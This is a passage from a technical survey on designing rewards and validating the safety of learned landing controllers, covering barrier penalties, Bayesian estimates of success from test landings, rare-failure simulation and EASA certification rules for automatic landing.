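All the methods so far can leave the decisive feedback until touchdown, when the mistake may have happened seconds earlier. Shankar and colleagues add a penalty during the descent, based on the stopping margin h, which is the height left over after allowing for the distance needed to brake. The penalty is a Huber function of

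max(0, −h) / 0.25 m.

The penalty is zero as long as the drone can still slow down in time. Otherwise, it grows with the square of a small shortfall and in proportion to a large one. The drone in the earlier example needs 0.39 metres to slow from 0.8 m/s to an acceptable speed. If it has only 0.30 metres, the penalty begins about seven decisions before contact.

Control engineers call h a barrier function. A barrier function usually defines a safe set, and a controller keeps the vehicle inside that set by limiting how fast h can shrink. Used as a penalty, h only discourages the policy from leaving the set. Shankar and colleagues combine this penalty with a touchdown bonus for meeting all five limits. The bonus increases as the drone lands further inside them.

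The drone also has to choose a good moment to land on a deck that moves up and down. Shankar and colleagues replay recorded ship motion in 4,096 simulations at once. During training, the critic receives the deck's height over the next 6 seconds, which is available in simulation. The policy receives only its previous command and quantities that the drone can measure or estimate in flight. It has a recurrent network, whose memory can retain the deck's recent motion. Policies without memory did not learn to land.

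In simulation, they compared five controllers over about 10,500 touchdowns each:

| Controller | Speed just before contact |
|---|---|
| Complete method | Median 0.044 m/s |
| Same training without the barrier penalty | Median 0.077 m/s |
| Learned policy whose critic has no forecast | No better than the conventional controller |
| Conventional position and velocity controller | Below 0.25 m/s in most landings |
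| Constant descent at 0.25 m/s | Above 0.25 m/s in 41% of landings |

The barrier penalty lowered the median vertical speed by 43 percent. Without the critic's forecast, the learned policy had no advantage over the conventional controller. These results cover only vertical speed, so they do not show how much the penalty improved the joint success rate.

In the flight tests, the drone landed on a moving platform in all 51 attempts. A monitor used the same barrier to interrupt unsafe descents and return the drone to a hover to try again. The drone landed on the first descent in 77 percent of flights guided by motion capture and 50 percent of those guided by its own camera. The median time from the start of the landing to contact was 6.5 seconds with motion capture and 7.3 seconds with the camera.

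Landings were harder in flight than in simulation. Mean speeds at thrust cut-off, before the final drop, already exceeded the 0.25 m/s limit used in training.

Part of the difficulty was sensing. The camera system's estimate of vertical speed lagged the true value by about half a second. In ten flights, this lag led the monitor to interrupt a descent while the drone still had 0.06 to 0.37 metres of stopping margin. Shankar and colleagues found that the margin would soon have run out in only two of the ten. In another flight, the speed estimate failed and read zero, and the drone cut its thrust while closing at 0.54 m/s.

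If height and speed are known exactly and braking stays within the assumed maximum, a controller that enforces the barrier condition keeps h at or above zero. The training penalty does not guarantee this. The barrier also covers only vertical motion, so a drone could keep its stopping margin and still miss the target or land with too much tilt.

### Judging a flight by its best and worst moments

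A more radical approach replaces the sum of rewards with a value that depends on the extremes of a flight. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, study what they call the reach-always-avoid problem. The vehicle must reach a goal at some point and avoid failure throughout, including afterwards. The value of a flight is

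V = min{maxₜ r(sₜ), minₜ q(sₜ)}.

The function r is positive inside the goal, and q is positive outside the hazards. V is therefore positive only if the vehicle reaches the goal and never enters a hazard. Extra reward at other moments cannot compensate for failure.

For a landing, r could equal the worst touchdown margin M at first contact and −1 at every other moment. The function q could be the smallest margin on conditions that must always hold, such as staying clear of obstacles and not toppling. If a vehicle touches down with M = 0.3 but later tips until q falls to −0.2, the flight's value is −0.2. The reach-avoid value used in earlier work would not depend on anything that happened after the vehicle reached the goal.

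The touchdown limits must go into r as a single minimum, so that the drone has to meet them all at the same moment. Sharpless and colleagues also study a problem with two goals that the vehicle may reach at different times. That formulation would be wrong for touchdown limits, because a drone could satisfy it by passing over the pad too fast and slowing down later somewhere else.

A policy learns this value in two stages. The first finds V_A(s), the best worst-case safety margin that the vehicle can maintain from state s onwards. The second reduces the reward for reaching the goal to

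r̃(s) = min{r(s), V_A(s)}

and solves

V(s) = min{q(s), max{r̃(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}},

where f(s, a) is the next state after action a. The inner maximum compares the reward for reaching the goal now with the best value available by continuing. The outer minimum ensures that the value is never higher than the current safety margin. For example, a lander may touch down near the edge of a pad with M = 0.4, but slide so fast that it will fall off whatever it does. If V_A is −0.1 there, r̃ is also −0.1 and the touchdown does not count as a success.

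The best action may also depend on what has already happened. Before reaching the goal, the policy might have to take a risk that would be pointless afterwards. Sharpless and colleagues add two numbers to the state, the best r and the worst q so far, and prove that adding more of the history to the state would not improve the best policy.

They also show why it isn't enough to learn each objective separately and take the smaller value. Their example is a boat in a strong current that can reach either of two islands but not both. Each island has a positive value on its own, even though the boat can't complete the joint task. Similarly, a drone blown off course may be able to reach the pad by tilting steeply, or land upright beside it, but not land upright on the pad. The separate values would still suggest that a safe landing was possible.

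Sharpless and colleagues adapted PPO and compared it with ten other methods in four simulated environments. In one task, an F-16 had to fly through a target area and then avoid a wall behind it. In another, a two-legged running robot had to jump over an obstacle to reach a target, then avoid a second obstacle beyond it. They tested each policy on 1,000 flights or runs. Their method came first or second in every task. Most of the other methods often met one objective, but as the tasks became harder, few met both. A high success rate on one objective was therefore a poor guide to the success rate on both together.

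None of the tasks was a landing, and the theory assumes the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. With random disturbances, the algorithm averages the values, and a positive average can include some failures. Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees for random dynamics need more work. They added noise to the running robot's motion. In the reach-always-avoid task, their method beat the next best by 8 to 22 percent up to moderate noise, but all methods did equally badly at the highest noise level. These comparisons use the best of three training runs, which may overstate what a single run would achieve.

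### Touchdown conditions as constraints in a model

Written out, the minimum-fuel problem that Gaudet and colleagues give as the standard form of trajectory optimisation is to choose the thrust T over time to

minimise ∫‖T‖ dt, subject to
r(t_f) = r_f, v(t_f) = v_f and T_min ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ T_max,

as well as the equations of motion. The first two conditions fix the position and velocity at touchdown. A solution has to meet them exactly in the model, and no fuel saving can compensate for missing them.

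The minimum thrust makes this problem difficult. Solvers work most reliably on convex problems, in which any point between two permitted choices is also permitted. Gaudet and colleagues' engines produce between 1,000 and 5,000 newtons. Halfway between full thrust to the left and full thrust to the right is zero thrust, which lies outside that range. Lossless convexification replaces the thrust constraint with a convex one, chosen so that the best solution to the new problem is also the best for the original. The solver can then find that solution within a bounded time, so the method is suitable for use during a descent. A convex solver can also establish when no trajectory in the model meets the conditions.

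These assurances hold only for the model. According to Gaudet and colleagues, the lossless method treats the lander as a single point and leaves out air drag. A separate controller must turn the planned thrust into engine commands and control the attitude. A later method by Szmuk and Açıkmeşe includes attitude by repeatedly solving a simplified problem around the previous solution until the trajectory stops changing. It assumes the lander's resistance to rotation stays constant, although that resistance changes as fuel burns.

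Small model errors can have large effects. Consider again a rocket stage that falls at 50 m/s and plans to stop in exactly 125 metres by braking at 10 m/s². If its engine delivers 2 percent less braking than the model predicts, the stage reaches the ground at

√(50² − 2 × 9.8 × 125) ≈ 7 m/s.

Recalculating the trajectory once, halfway down, would reduce this to about 5 m/s, even if the new plan contained the same error. Frequent recalculation would reduce it further, provided the engine had thrust in reserve. A plan that uses the engine's full braking from the start leaves no thrust for such corrections.

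Gaudet and colleagues compared their learned policy with an optimised trajectory from the same starting point. The policy used 290 kilograms of fuel and the trajectory 250, a difference they attribute to the shaping reward. However, the trajectory ignored attitude control, and a controller following it in a realistic simulation would need more fuel.

Gaudet and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can use a more detailed simulator than most optimisation methods can handle, and can vary quantities such as the lander's mass between flights. Their policy also produces a command in less than a millisecond. But a learned policy also depends on a model, so training cannot prepare it for an important effect that the simulator leaves out. It also lacks a solver's check that the touchdown conditions hold.

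### Choosing a method

A designer could combine these methods, for example by using a stopping-margin penalty to guide training, a bonus for meeting all the limits to define success, and a cap on the failure rate to balance safety against fuel.

| Method | When it fits | What it secures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-limits bonus | An existing controller or easier starting points make early successes possible | Ranks policies by joint success rate if it is the only reward and there is no discounting | Gives no credit for near misses, and other rewards can outweigh it |
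| Multiplied terms | Several quantities should be good together, without sharp limits | One very bad value brings the whole term close to zero | Can rank a failed landing above a safe one |
| Worst margin with an all-limits bonus | The designer wants comfortable margins as well as success | Limits how much success rate the margin can outweigh | Fuel or other rewards can bring back the trade-off |
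| Cap on the failure rate | The specification gives an acceptable failure rate and a separate objective such as fuel | Adjusts the penalty for failure automatically | Rare failures make the adjustment erratic, and the final policy may break the cap |
| Stopping-margin penalty | The vehicle can become unable to brake well before contact | Gives feedback while the vehicle is still descending | Covers one danger and guarantees nothing by itself |
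| Reach-always-avoid value | The vehicle must land and then stay safe | A positive value means success if the value is exact and there is no noise | Has no guarantee in random wind and no published landing test in the study above |
| Trajectory optimisation | An accurate model and enough computing time are available | The planned touchdown meets every condition in the model | Model errors and poor tracking can break the limits in flight |

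## How many test landings support a claim of safety

A trained policy has a true joint success rate, which test flights can only estimate. Ten safe landings out of ten and 200 out of 200 both give an observed rate of 100 percent, as Jiang and Yang point out, but the second result is far stronger evidence. The evaluator needs to know how likely the true rate is to meet the requirement, given the test results.

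### From test results to a probability

Each rollout either passes or fails the joint criterion, and p is the true joint success rate. If the rollouts are independent and p is the same for all of them, the probability of a particular sequence of s passes and f failures is pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ.

The evaluator also needs a prior, which describes the possible values of p before testing. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Combining it with the results gives the posterior, the updated distribution of p:

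p | data ~ Beta(s + 1, f + 1).

With a uniform prior, the posterior for the landing success probability p after s successes and f failures is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, and it narrows as flights accumulate. *Memory Without Curation*, a robotics paper from 2026, uses the same posterior to show the uncertainty in measured success rates.

If the specification requires a joint success rate of at least p₀, the probability that the policy meets it is the area under the curve above p₀:

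q = P(p ≥ p₀ | data).

When all n flights pass, the curve is (n + 1)pⁿ, and integrating it gives

q = 1 − p₀ⁿ⁺¹.

For a requirement of 95 percent, ten clean landings give q = 0.43 and 200 give q = 0.99997. When some flights fail, 1 − q equals the probability that a policy with a success rate of exactly p₀ would fail at most f times in n + 1 flights:

1 − q = Σ C(n + 1, k)(1 − p₀)ᵏ p₀ⁿ⁺¹⁻ᵏ, with the sum running from k = 0 to f.

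### The number of flights for a given requirement

Suppose the evaluator wants q to be at least 0.95 for p₀ = 0.95. Without failures, 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ must be no more than 0.05, so n + 1 must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, and the evaluator needs at least 58 flights. With one failure, the second formula gives a minimum of 92 flights. Two failures raise the minimum to 123.

| Required joint success rate | Flights needed with no failures | Flights needed with one failure |
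|---|---|---|
| 95% | 58 | 92 |
| 99% | 298 | 472 |
| 99.9% | 2,994 | About 4,740 |
| 99.9999% | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

When the allowed failure rate is low, the number of clean landings needed is roughly 3 divided by that rate. The last row corresponds to an exceedance probability of one in a million, which aviation uses for some limits on automatic landing. Landings in Chowdhury and Joshi's far-range study averaged 49 seconds, and at that length 3 million landings would take 4.7 years of continuous flight. A simulator can run many flights at once, but a test programme with a real vehicle could not complete anywhere near 3 million landings.

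The formulas also apply to earlier results. Shankar and colleagues' drone landed on the moving platform in all 51 flights. Even if every landing had met every limit, q for a 95 percent requirement would be only 0.93. But two flights exceeded the speed limit at thrust cut-off, which lowers q to 0.49. Chowdhury and Joshi's 20 failures in 100,000 windless simulated flights support a much stronger claim, a 95 percent posterior probability that the true joint success rate in that simulator is at least 99.97 percent.

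### Twelve frozen policies and a rule for approval

Jiang and Yang, two independent researchers, applied this method to learned landing controllers in a May 2026 preprint. Their simplified two-dimensional simulator randomizes the starting altitude, speed and pitch, and adds sensor noise, actuator variation and other disturbances. They saved a PPO policy after every million training steps, up to 10 million. They saved a SAC policy after 1 million and 2 million steps, then stopped training SAC because it was already landing safely almost every time.

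Each saved policy then flew up to 100 new rollouts, separate from its training flights. A rollout passed if it met all six touchdown limits. After each one, Jiang and Yang updated q for p₀ = 0.95 and applied a three-way rule:

- Approve the policy if q is at least 0.95.
- Reject it if q is 0.05 or less.
- Otherwise continue testing, up to 100 rollouts.

The rule allows no decision before rollout 30. Without a minimum, it would reject a policy before the first flight, because the uniform prior gives q = 0.05. At rollout 30, four failures are enough to reject a policy (q = 0.018), but three are not (q = 0.067).

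The table combines the reported results with a recalculation. The fourth column gives the number of passes in 100 flights that reproduces each q. A dash means that q rounds to zero, so many different counts fit it.

| Policy | Reported success rate | Reported q | Matching passes in 100 | Decision and rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-1M | 41.3% | 0.0000 | – | Reject, 30 |
| PPO-2M | 89.8% | 0.0123 | 90 | Reject, 32 |
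| PPO-3M | 82.1% | 0.0000 | – | Reject, 30 |
| PPO-4M | 78.9% | 0.0000 | – | Reject, 30 |
| PPO-5M | 79.4% | 0.0000 | – | Reject, 30 |
| PPO-6M | 88.6% | 0.0046 | 89 | Reject, 31 |
| PPO-7M | 94.1% | 0.2415 | 94 | Continue, 100 |
| PPO-8M | 87.2% | 0.0005 | 87 | Reject, 30 |
| PPO-9M | 88.9% | 0.0046 | 89 | Reject, 31 |
| PPO-10M | 95.7% | 0.5729 | 96 | Continue, 100 |
| SAC-1M | 88.0% | 0.0016 | 88 | Reject, 30 |
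| SAC-2M | 99.0% | 0.9645 | 99 | Approve, 74 |

An observed success rate above 95 percent is not enough to approve a policy. PPO-10M exceeds that rate, but the probability that its true success rate meets the requirement is only 57 percent. If it kept passing 96 percent of its flights, it would need about 1,300 flights for approval.

Jiang and Yang also compare the return of each PPO rollout with whether it landed safely. Returns generally rose during training, yet some flights with fairly high returns still broke a touchdown limit. The success rate fell from 89.8 percent at 2 million steps to 78.9 percent at 4 million, and from 94.1 percent at 7 million to 87.2 percent at 8 million. With about 100 flights per policy, chance could explain part of these drops. The comparison supports the claim that return is a poor substitute for a joint success rate. However, Jiang and Yang describe their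 reward only in words, so a reader cannot tell which terms outweighed a failed landing.

### Two inconsistencies in the figures

A success rate of 95.7 percent is impossible in exactly 100 flights, because each flight counts for one percentage point. Every q that does not round to zero matches the value calculated from the reported rate after rounding it to a whole number of passes in 100. The rates may have come from a larger set of flights, and Jiang and Yang may have rounded them before calculating q. If so, q understates the evidence. For example, 957 passes in 1,000 flights would give PPO-10M a q of about 0.83 instead of 0.57, although the decision would still be to continue.

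The approval of SAC-2M at rollout 74 also conflicts with the stated rule. A policy without failures reaches q = 0.95 at rollout 58, so testing would have stopped there. A policy with one failure in its first 58 flights has q = 0.89 at rollout 74 and can't reach 0.95 before rollout 92. A policy with two failures can't reach 0.95 within 100 flights. Approval is therefore possible only at rollout 58 or 92. The 74 might be an average over several test sequences or come from a different setting, but the preprint mentions neither.

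These problems do not affect the formulas or the main lesson from PPO-10M. Publishing the number of passes and flights would have prevented the first problem. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a paper on robot hands, describes a testing protocol that requires counts instead of percentages. Under this protocol, researchers also write the success criteria before the test, and someone who did not write them scores the runs.

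### Checking the results after every flight

The chance that a rule approves an inadequate policy depends on how often the evaluator checks the results, even though the posterior does not depend on why testing stopped. Jiang and Yang leave a large-scale test of false approvals to future work, but calculating the chance of one under their rule is short.

Consider a policy whose true rate is exactly 95 percent. It passes its first 58 flights with probability 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1 percent. The rule then gives it a second chance, because a policy with one failure in those 58 flights can still win approval at rollout 92. This adds 58 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹¹, or 2.7 percent, for a total of 7.8 percent. The same calculation for other policies gives:

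| True joint success rate | Chance of approval within 100 flights |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 7.8% |
| 98% | 49% |
| 99% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% |

The rule rarely approves a clearly inadequate policy, but it fails to approve half of the policies that succeed 98 percent of the time. A developer who tests many saved policies has more chances of a lucky result. If twelve policies all had a true success rate of 95 percent, the rule would have a 62 percent chance of approving at least one.

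A sequential test controls this error from the start. One version compares the probability of the results under two success rates, such as 99 and 95 percent. Each pass multiplies the ratio of these probabilities by 0.99/0.95, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05. The evaluator approves the policy if the ratio reaches 20. A policy with a true rate of 95 percent or less has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching that ratio, however often the evaluator checks. Approval takes 73 landings without a failure instead of 58, or 113 landings with one failure.

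Sequential tests can also compare two policies. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces STEP, a test that adapts the number of trials to the difficulty of the comparison. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports savings of up to 32 percent from a sequential test on robot policies, with no loss of correctness or power. It also warns that some bounds for a fixed number of trials do not allow early stopping.

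Graded scores, an approach developed in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), can further reduce the number of trials needed. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 18 trials with a continuous score establish a difference that would take 80 pass-or-fail trials. A designer choosing between two landing policies could score each landing by its worst normalised margin, M. Approval should still depend on passes and failures, because the average margin can be high even when some landings fail.

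### Flights that share their conditions

The formulas treat every flight as independent evidence. In a simulator, fresh random conditions for each flight make that reasonable. Real flights often share a day's weather, a battery, a camera calibration or an operator, so their results tend to resemble each other. A common approximation for groups of m flights with correlation ρ gives an effective number of

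n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose a team makes ten flights on each of ten days, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.3. The 100 flights then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. If all of them pass, q for a 95 percent requirement is roughly 0.76, compared with 0.99 for 100 independent flights. Flying on more days would help more than adding flights to each day.

The unit of testing also depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that support for a claim about objects a robot has never handled depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. Similarly, 1,000 landings on one pad are weak evidence of how often a drone would land safely on other pads.

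Pooling results from different conditions also needs care. *Memory Without Curation* combines tasks into one posterior but acknowledges that this treats them as exchangeable, though they are not identical repetitions. Shankar and colleagues' 51 flights used two kinds of position sensing, so the q values above describe that mixture, and each kind has fewer than 51 flights of evidence.

### A success rate for one set of conditions

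The joint success rate is an average over the operating distribution. Jiang and Yang write this as

p = E[p(ζ)], with ζ drawn from G,

where ζ is a set of conditions, such as wind and starting speed, G is their assumed distribution, and p(ζ) is the success rate under those conditions. Changing G changes p even if the policy stays the same.

Chowdhury and Joshi's policy had a 96.7 percent success rate in their mix of winds, which would meet a 95 percent requirement. If an operator flew 60 percent of landings at wind severities up to 0.6 and 40 percent above 0.8, the rate would fall to about 94.6 percent and the policy would miss the requirement.

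Even a mathematical proof of safety covers only its stated conditions. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) tests a neural network that drives a simulated car up a hill. Earlier researchers had proved that the network would score above 90 from every starting position in a given range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting velocity, the network failed about 16 times per million in 50 million simulated runs.

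Unmodelled conditions matter most when the allowed failure rate is very low. Suppose a simulator omits a type of gust that occurs in one landing out of 10,000 and always causes a crash. Three million clean simulated landings would support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, but the real rate would be at least 100 times higher. Running more landings in the same simulator would not reveal the error.

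### Reaching rare failures in stages

Even in an accurate simulator, a one-in-a-million failure takes about a million flights on average to occur by chance. Subset simulation reaches such failures through a series of more likely events. Zuev (2015) illustrates the idea with coin flips in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*. A long run of heads is rare, but each additional head has a probability of one half, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole run.

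For a landing, the stages can be progressively smaller margins to a limit:

1. Simulate 500 landings from the operating distribution and rank them by margin.
2. Find the margin that separates the worst 50 from the rest. About one landing in ten falls below it.
3. Start from the conditions of those 50 landings and change the wind and other inputs slightly. Accept or refuse each change by a rule that preserves the operating distribution, and refuse any that takes the margin back above the threshold. Continue until there are 500 landings below it.
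4. Take the worst 50 of the new set and repeat.

If F is the failure event and F₁, F₂, …, F_m = F are the stages, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1}).

If each stage has a probability of 0.1, six stages have a combined probability of one in a million. If the threshold after six stages is still inside the limit, the estimated probability of exceeding the limit is below one in a million.

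### Subset simulation of aircraft landings

Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016), in *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System*, applied this method to a light aircraft's conventional controller, which did not use machine learning. They set seven limits, on the nearest and farthest touchdown points, sideways deviation, pitch, bank, vertical speed and crab angle (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway). The allowed probability of exceeding each limit was one in a million.

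They used 500 samples per stage and report results for two limits:

| Quantity | Limit | Value with a one-in-a-million exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|
| Crab angle | 5° | 2.5° |
| Bank angle | 5° | 3.6° |

Subset simulation used roughly 3,000 landings for each limit and estimated a one-in-a-million probability with a standard deviation of about 35 percent of the estimate. Ordinary random simulation would need 1 / (10⁻⁶ × 0.35²), or about 8 million landings, for the same precision.

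The result applies only to light winds. Mumm and colleagues took their wind distribution from the European rules for automatic landing, but cut it off at 5 knots in either direction. Without the cutoff, about 70 percent of crosswinds would exceed 5 knots, given the standard deviation of 6.85 m/s they list for crosswind. They acknowledge that the system still needs analysis with stronger winds, aerodynamic uncertainty and more sensor errors.

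Later work extends the method to other aircraft and to recorded flight data. *Efficient Estimation of Probability of Exceeding Performance Limits for Automatic Landing Systems* (Mishra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a system for a DA42 research aircraft, where the allowed probabilities of exceeding a limit range from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. In a thesis on hard landings, Widodo checked an aircraft model against flight-recorder data. Ten independent runs with 4,000 samples in total put the probability of a touchdown above 1.8 g at about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

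Such small probabilities depend heavily on the extremes of the input distributions. In *Using Subset Simulation to Quantify Stakeholder Contribution to Runway Overrun*, Drees, Wang and Holzapfel (2014) fitted several distributions to touchdown distances. The normal distribution ranked tenth and underestimated how often aircraft landed far down the runway, even though the data contained such landings. An evaluator who used it would underestimate the risk of an overrun, even if the simulation sampled from it accurately.

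### One limit at a time or all together

Mumm and colleagues use a separate run for each limit, but also check every simulated landing against the other limits. If the probability of exceeding each of the seven limits is below one in a million, the probability of exceeding at least one is below seven in a million.

A designer could instead use the worst normalised margin M to estimate the joint failure probability in a single run. This saves simulations but can miss a failure. In Chowdhury and Joshi's far-range study, vertical speed was usually closest to its limit, yet all 20 failures were landings that missed the pad. A run based on M would concentrate first on fast touchdowns and might drop the flights drifting towards the edge of the pad. Using a separate run for each limit reduces that risk.

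Staged methods can also struggle when the dangerous conditions form an irregular region. Sinha and colleagues compared ordinary simulation, multilevel splitting, and their own method, neural bridge sampling. Multilevel splitting uses hard thresholds much like those in subset simulation. Neural bridge sampling instead gives gradually more weight to flights close to failure. It uses gradients from the simulator to find worse conditions, and a neural network to make successive stages overlap.

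Two of their tests simulated rockets with conventional controllers landing in random gusts. A landing failed if it was more than 15 metres from the pad's centre. Within each test, every method was allowed the same number of simulator runs, from 50,000 to 100,000 depending on the test. The table gives each estimate's typical error, calculated from the published mean-square errors, as a share of the true failure rate.

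| Test | Failures per million | Ordinary simulation | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| First rocket | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Second rocket | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |

Multilevel splitting worked well for the rockets but was worse than ordinary simulation for the car, whose failures occupy a very irregular region. An evaluator should therefore check a staged method like this against a large ordinary simulation for at least one less demanding limit, as Sinha and colleagues did with 50 million runs for the rockets.

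They also compared two learned policies for a car-racing game. The average returns were 903 and 899, a difference well within the variation between runs. But the first policy failed badly (scored below 150) about 25 times per million, compared with about 9.5 times for the second.

Some systems report only success or failure, without a margin that could define the stages. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) handles this case with a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts where the system will fail. The surrogate helps choose each new test, which may be in an unexplored region, near the predicted boundary of failure or inside a likely failure region. The method then estimates the failure probability from the surrogate, weighting each condition by how often it is expected to occur in operation.

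The method was applied to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. Only the approach angle and the distance to the runway varied, so the surrogate could be evaluated on a grid of 500 by 500 points. The rockets' gusts take 100 numbers to describe, which is too many for a grid, so a landing controller in turbulent wind would need another way to sample the surrogate.

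## How aviation certifies automatic landing

Airliners can land themselves in fog using conventional controllers that follow radio beams to the runway. In the most demanding of these landings, called Category III, the crew may not see the runway until they are less than 100 feet above it, or may not see it at all before touchdown. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows some of them when a pilot on the centreline can see runway lights or markings only 75 metres ahead, according to its *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* (2022). An airliner approaching at 140 knots covers that distance in about a second. The crew would have little time to correct a bad landing, so the manufacturer has to show in advance that the system will almost never produce one.

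### Five limits, each with its own probability

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) lists five ways for a touchdown to go wrong and gives an acceptable exceedance probability for each:

| Event at touchdown | "Average" probability | "Limit" probability |
|---|---|---|
| Too short: less than 60 m past the threshold (the start of the landing runway) | 1 in a million | 10 in a million |
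| Too long | 1 in a million beyond 823 m | 10 in a million beyond 914 m |
| Too far sideways: outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline | 1 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Load on the structure above its limit load | 1 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Bank angle at which a wing tip, engine nacelle or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 0.1 in a million | 1 in a million |

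The sideways limit assumes a runway 45 metres wide, so an aeroplane touching down at the limit has its outer wheels about 1.5 metres from the edge. EASA accepts other probabilities if a particular aeroplane's characteristics justify them.

The average column applies when wind, weight and other conditions all vary as they would in service. The limit column applies when one condition stays at its worst permitted value while the rest vary.

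The limit column reveals a danger that an average can hide. Suppose one flight in 1,000 carries its load unusually far aft, and the system lands too far down the runway on one in 2,000 of those flights. If it never does so otherwise, the average probability is 0.5 in a million, which is acceptable. With the load always in that position, the probability is 500 in a million, 50 times the value allowed in the limit column. Chowdhury and Joshi's simulated rocket showed the same pattern in strong wind.

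When a wind variable is at its worst value, EASA adjusts the average probability according to how often air traffic control reports winds of that strength to landing aircraft.

### From five probabilities to a joint success rate

EASA gives no figure for the joint success rate, but the table implies a bound. The probabilities in the average column add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 4.1 in a million, so a system that meets all five breaks at least one limit in at most about one landing in 244,000. With one condition at its worst, the bound is 41 in a million.

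Separate probabilities are stricter than a single cap on the total, because a manufacturer can't make up for breaking one limit too often by breaking the others less often. Suppose a system lands too long 3 times in a million and breaks each of the other four limits only 0.1 times in a million. Its chance of breaking any limit is at most 3.4 in a million, below the total of 4.1 that the table permits, but it still fails because it lands too long too often.

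Structural load needs a further step because it depends on more than one touchdown quantity. The limit load is the highest load that engineers expect the structure to meet in service. EASA lets the manufacturer check two causes "separately and independently":

- The sink rate must not exceed 10 feet per second (about 3 m/s) or the limit used to certify the aeroplane's structure, whichever is greater.
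- The side load must not exceed the limit for a landing in which the aeroplane drifts sideways.

If each check used the full allowance of one in a million, the bound on breaking any limit would rise from 4.1 to 5.1 in a million. Separate checks also pass a landing that is close to both limits at once, like the tilted, drifting lander in the earlier tip-over example. The structure therefore has to withstand the combination.

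### A simulation checked by about 100 real landings

The manufacturer demonstrates these probabilities mainly by simulation. The simulated landings vary the flap setting, weight, centre of gravity, wind, turbulence and wind shear. They also vary the errors in the radio beams and the tolerances of the aircraft's equipment.

The ground before the runway matters too, because many systems time the flare with a radio altimeter, which measures the height above whatever is directly below the aircraft. EASA describes airports with a 6-metre sea wall 60 metres before the threshold. As the aircraft crosses the wall, its measured height suddenly drops by 6 metres, even though its height above the runway has hardly changed. Other cases include a runway with a 0.8 percent slope and a hill that rises at 12.5 percent towards the threshold.

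Test pilots then fly typically about 100 landings to show that the simulation predicts the real aircraft's behaviour well enough to support a claimed failure probability of one in a million. Establishing that probability directly from flights would take about 3 million landings without a failure.

Agreement in ordinary conditions would be weak evidence about rare failures, so EASA also asks for tests near the edges. The flights should reach the full steady wind used in the simulation. If suitable weather doesn't arrive, the manufacturer can ask EASA to accept at least four landings in 80 percent of that wind or more. For a limit of 25 knots, that means at least 20 knots. Several conditions apply to this concession:

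- The four landings must show that the system still has control authority and performance in reserve.
- The simulation must match the flights.
- The aircraft's weight and balance must be close to the combination that determines the wind limit.
- The simulation must still show a margin at the full wind limit.

Certification also tests individual landings with errors that crews can reasonably be expected to make, such as approaching 5 knots too slowly or 10 knots too fast.

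EASA similarly limits extrapolation to high airports, where the air is thinner. A manufacturer seeking approval for airports at 8,000 feet can fly 10 to 15 landings at 5,000 feet and simulate the rest. For 10,000 feet, it must fly the landings at 9,000 feet or higher, and for 11,000 feet, EASA gives no credit for simulation.

Even with these checks, the final probability depends on how the simulation handles conditions that the test pilots never met. The test flights can reveal a general error in the model, but probably not one that appears only once in 100,000 landings.

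### Navigation errors that nobody notices

Some Category III systems use satellite navigation instead of radio beams. A ground station near the runway checks the satellite signals and broadcasts corrections, but its monitors can miss a fault. If they do, the aircraft accurately follows the wrong path, and the crew may see nothing unusual on their instruments.

EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.115 Performance demonstration* (2022) covers this case with a joint probability. For an error of size E, let P_miss(E) be the probability that the monitors fail to detect it. Let P_out(E) be the probability that the aircraft then lands outside the safe landing box, the area defined by the short, long and sideways limits. The requirement is

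P_miss(E) × P_out(E) < 10 in a million, for every E.

The manufacturer has to assume that the fault has occurred, however rare it is. It also has to test every size of error, since averaging over sizes could hide a dangerous one.

EASA illustrates the method with a hypothetical aeroplane that normally touches down 1,500 feet past the threshold, with a standard deviation of 220 feet. A touchdown less than 200 feet past the threshold is too short. In the example, each metre of error in the measured distance to a satellite can cause 5 metres of error in height. On a 3-degree path, each metre of height error moves the touchdown by about 19 metres if the flare does nothing to correct it. The table applies these figures to the highest miss probabilities allowed for the satellite monitor.

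| Height error | Monitor misses it | Too short, given the error | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 m | Up to 100% | 0.65 in a million | 0.65 in a million |
| 7.5 m | 1.2% | 80 in a million | 1.0 in a million |
| 10 m | 0.063% | 1,100 in a million | 0.7 in a million |
| 13.5 m | 0.001% | 19,000 in a million | 0.2 in a million |
| 20 m | 0.001% | 410,000 in a million | 4.1 in a million |

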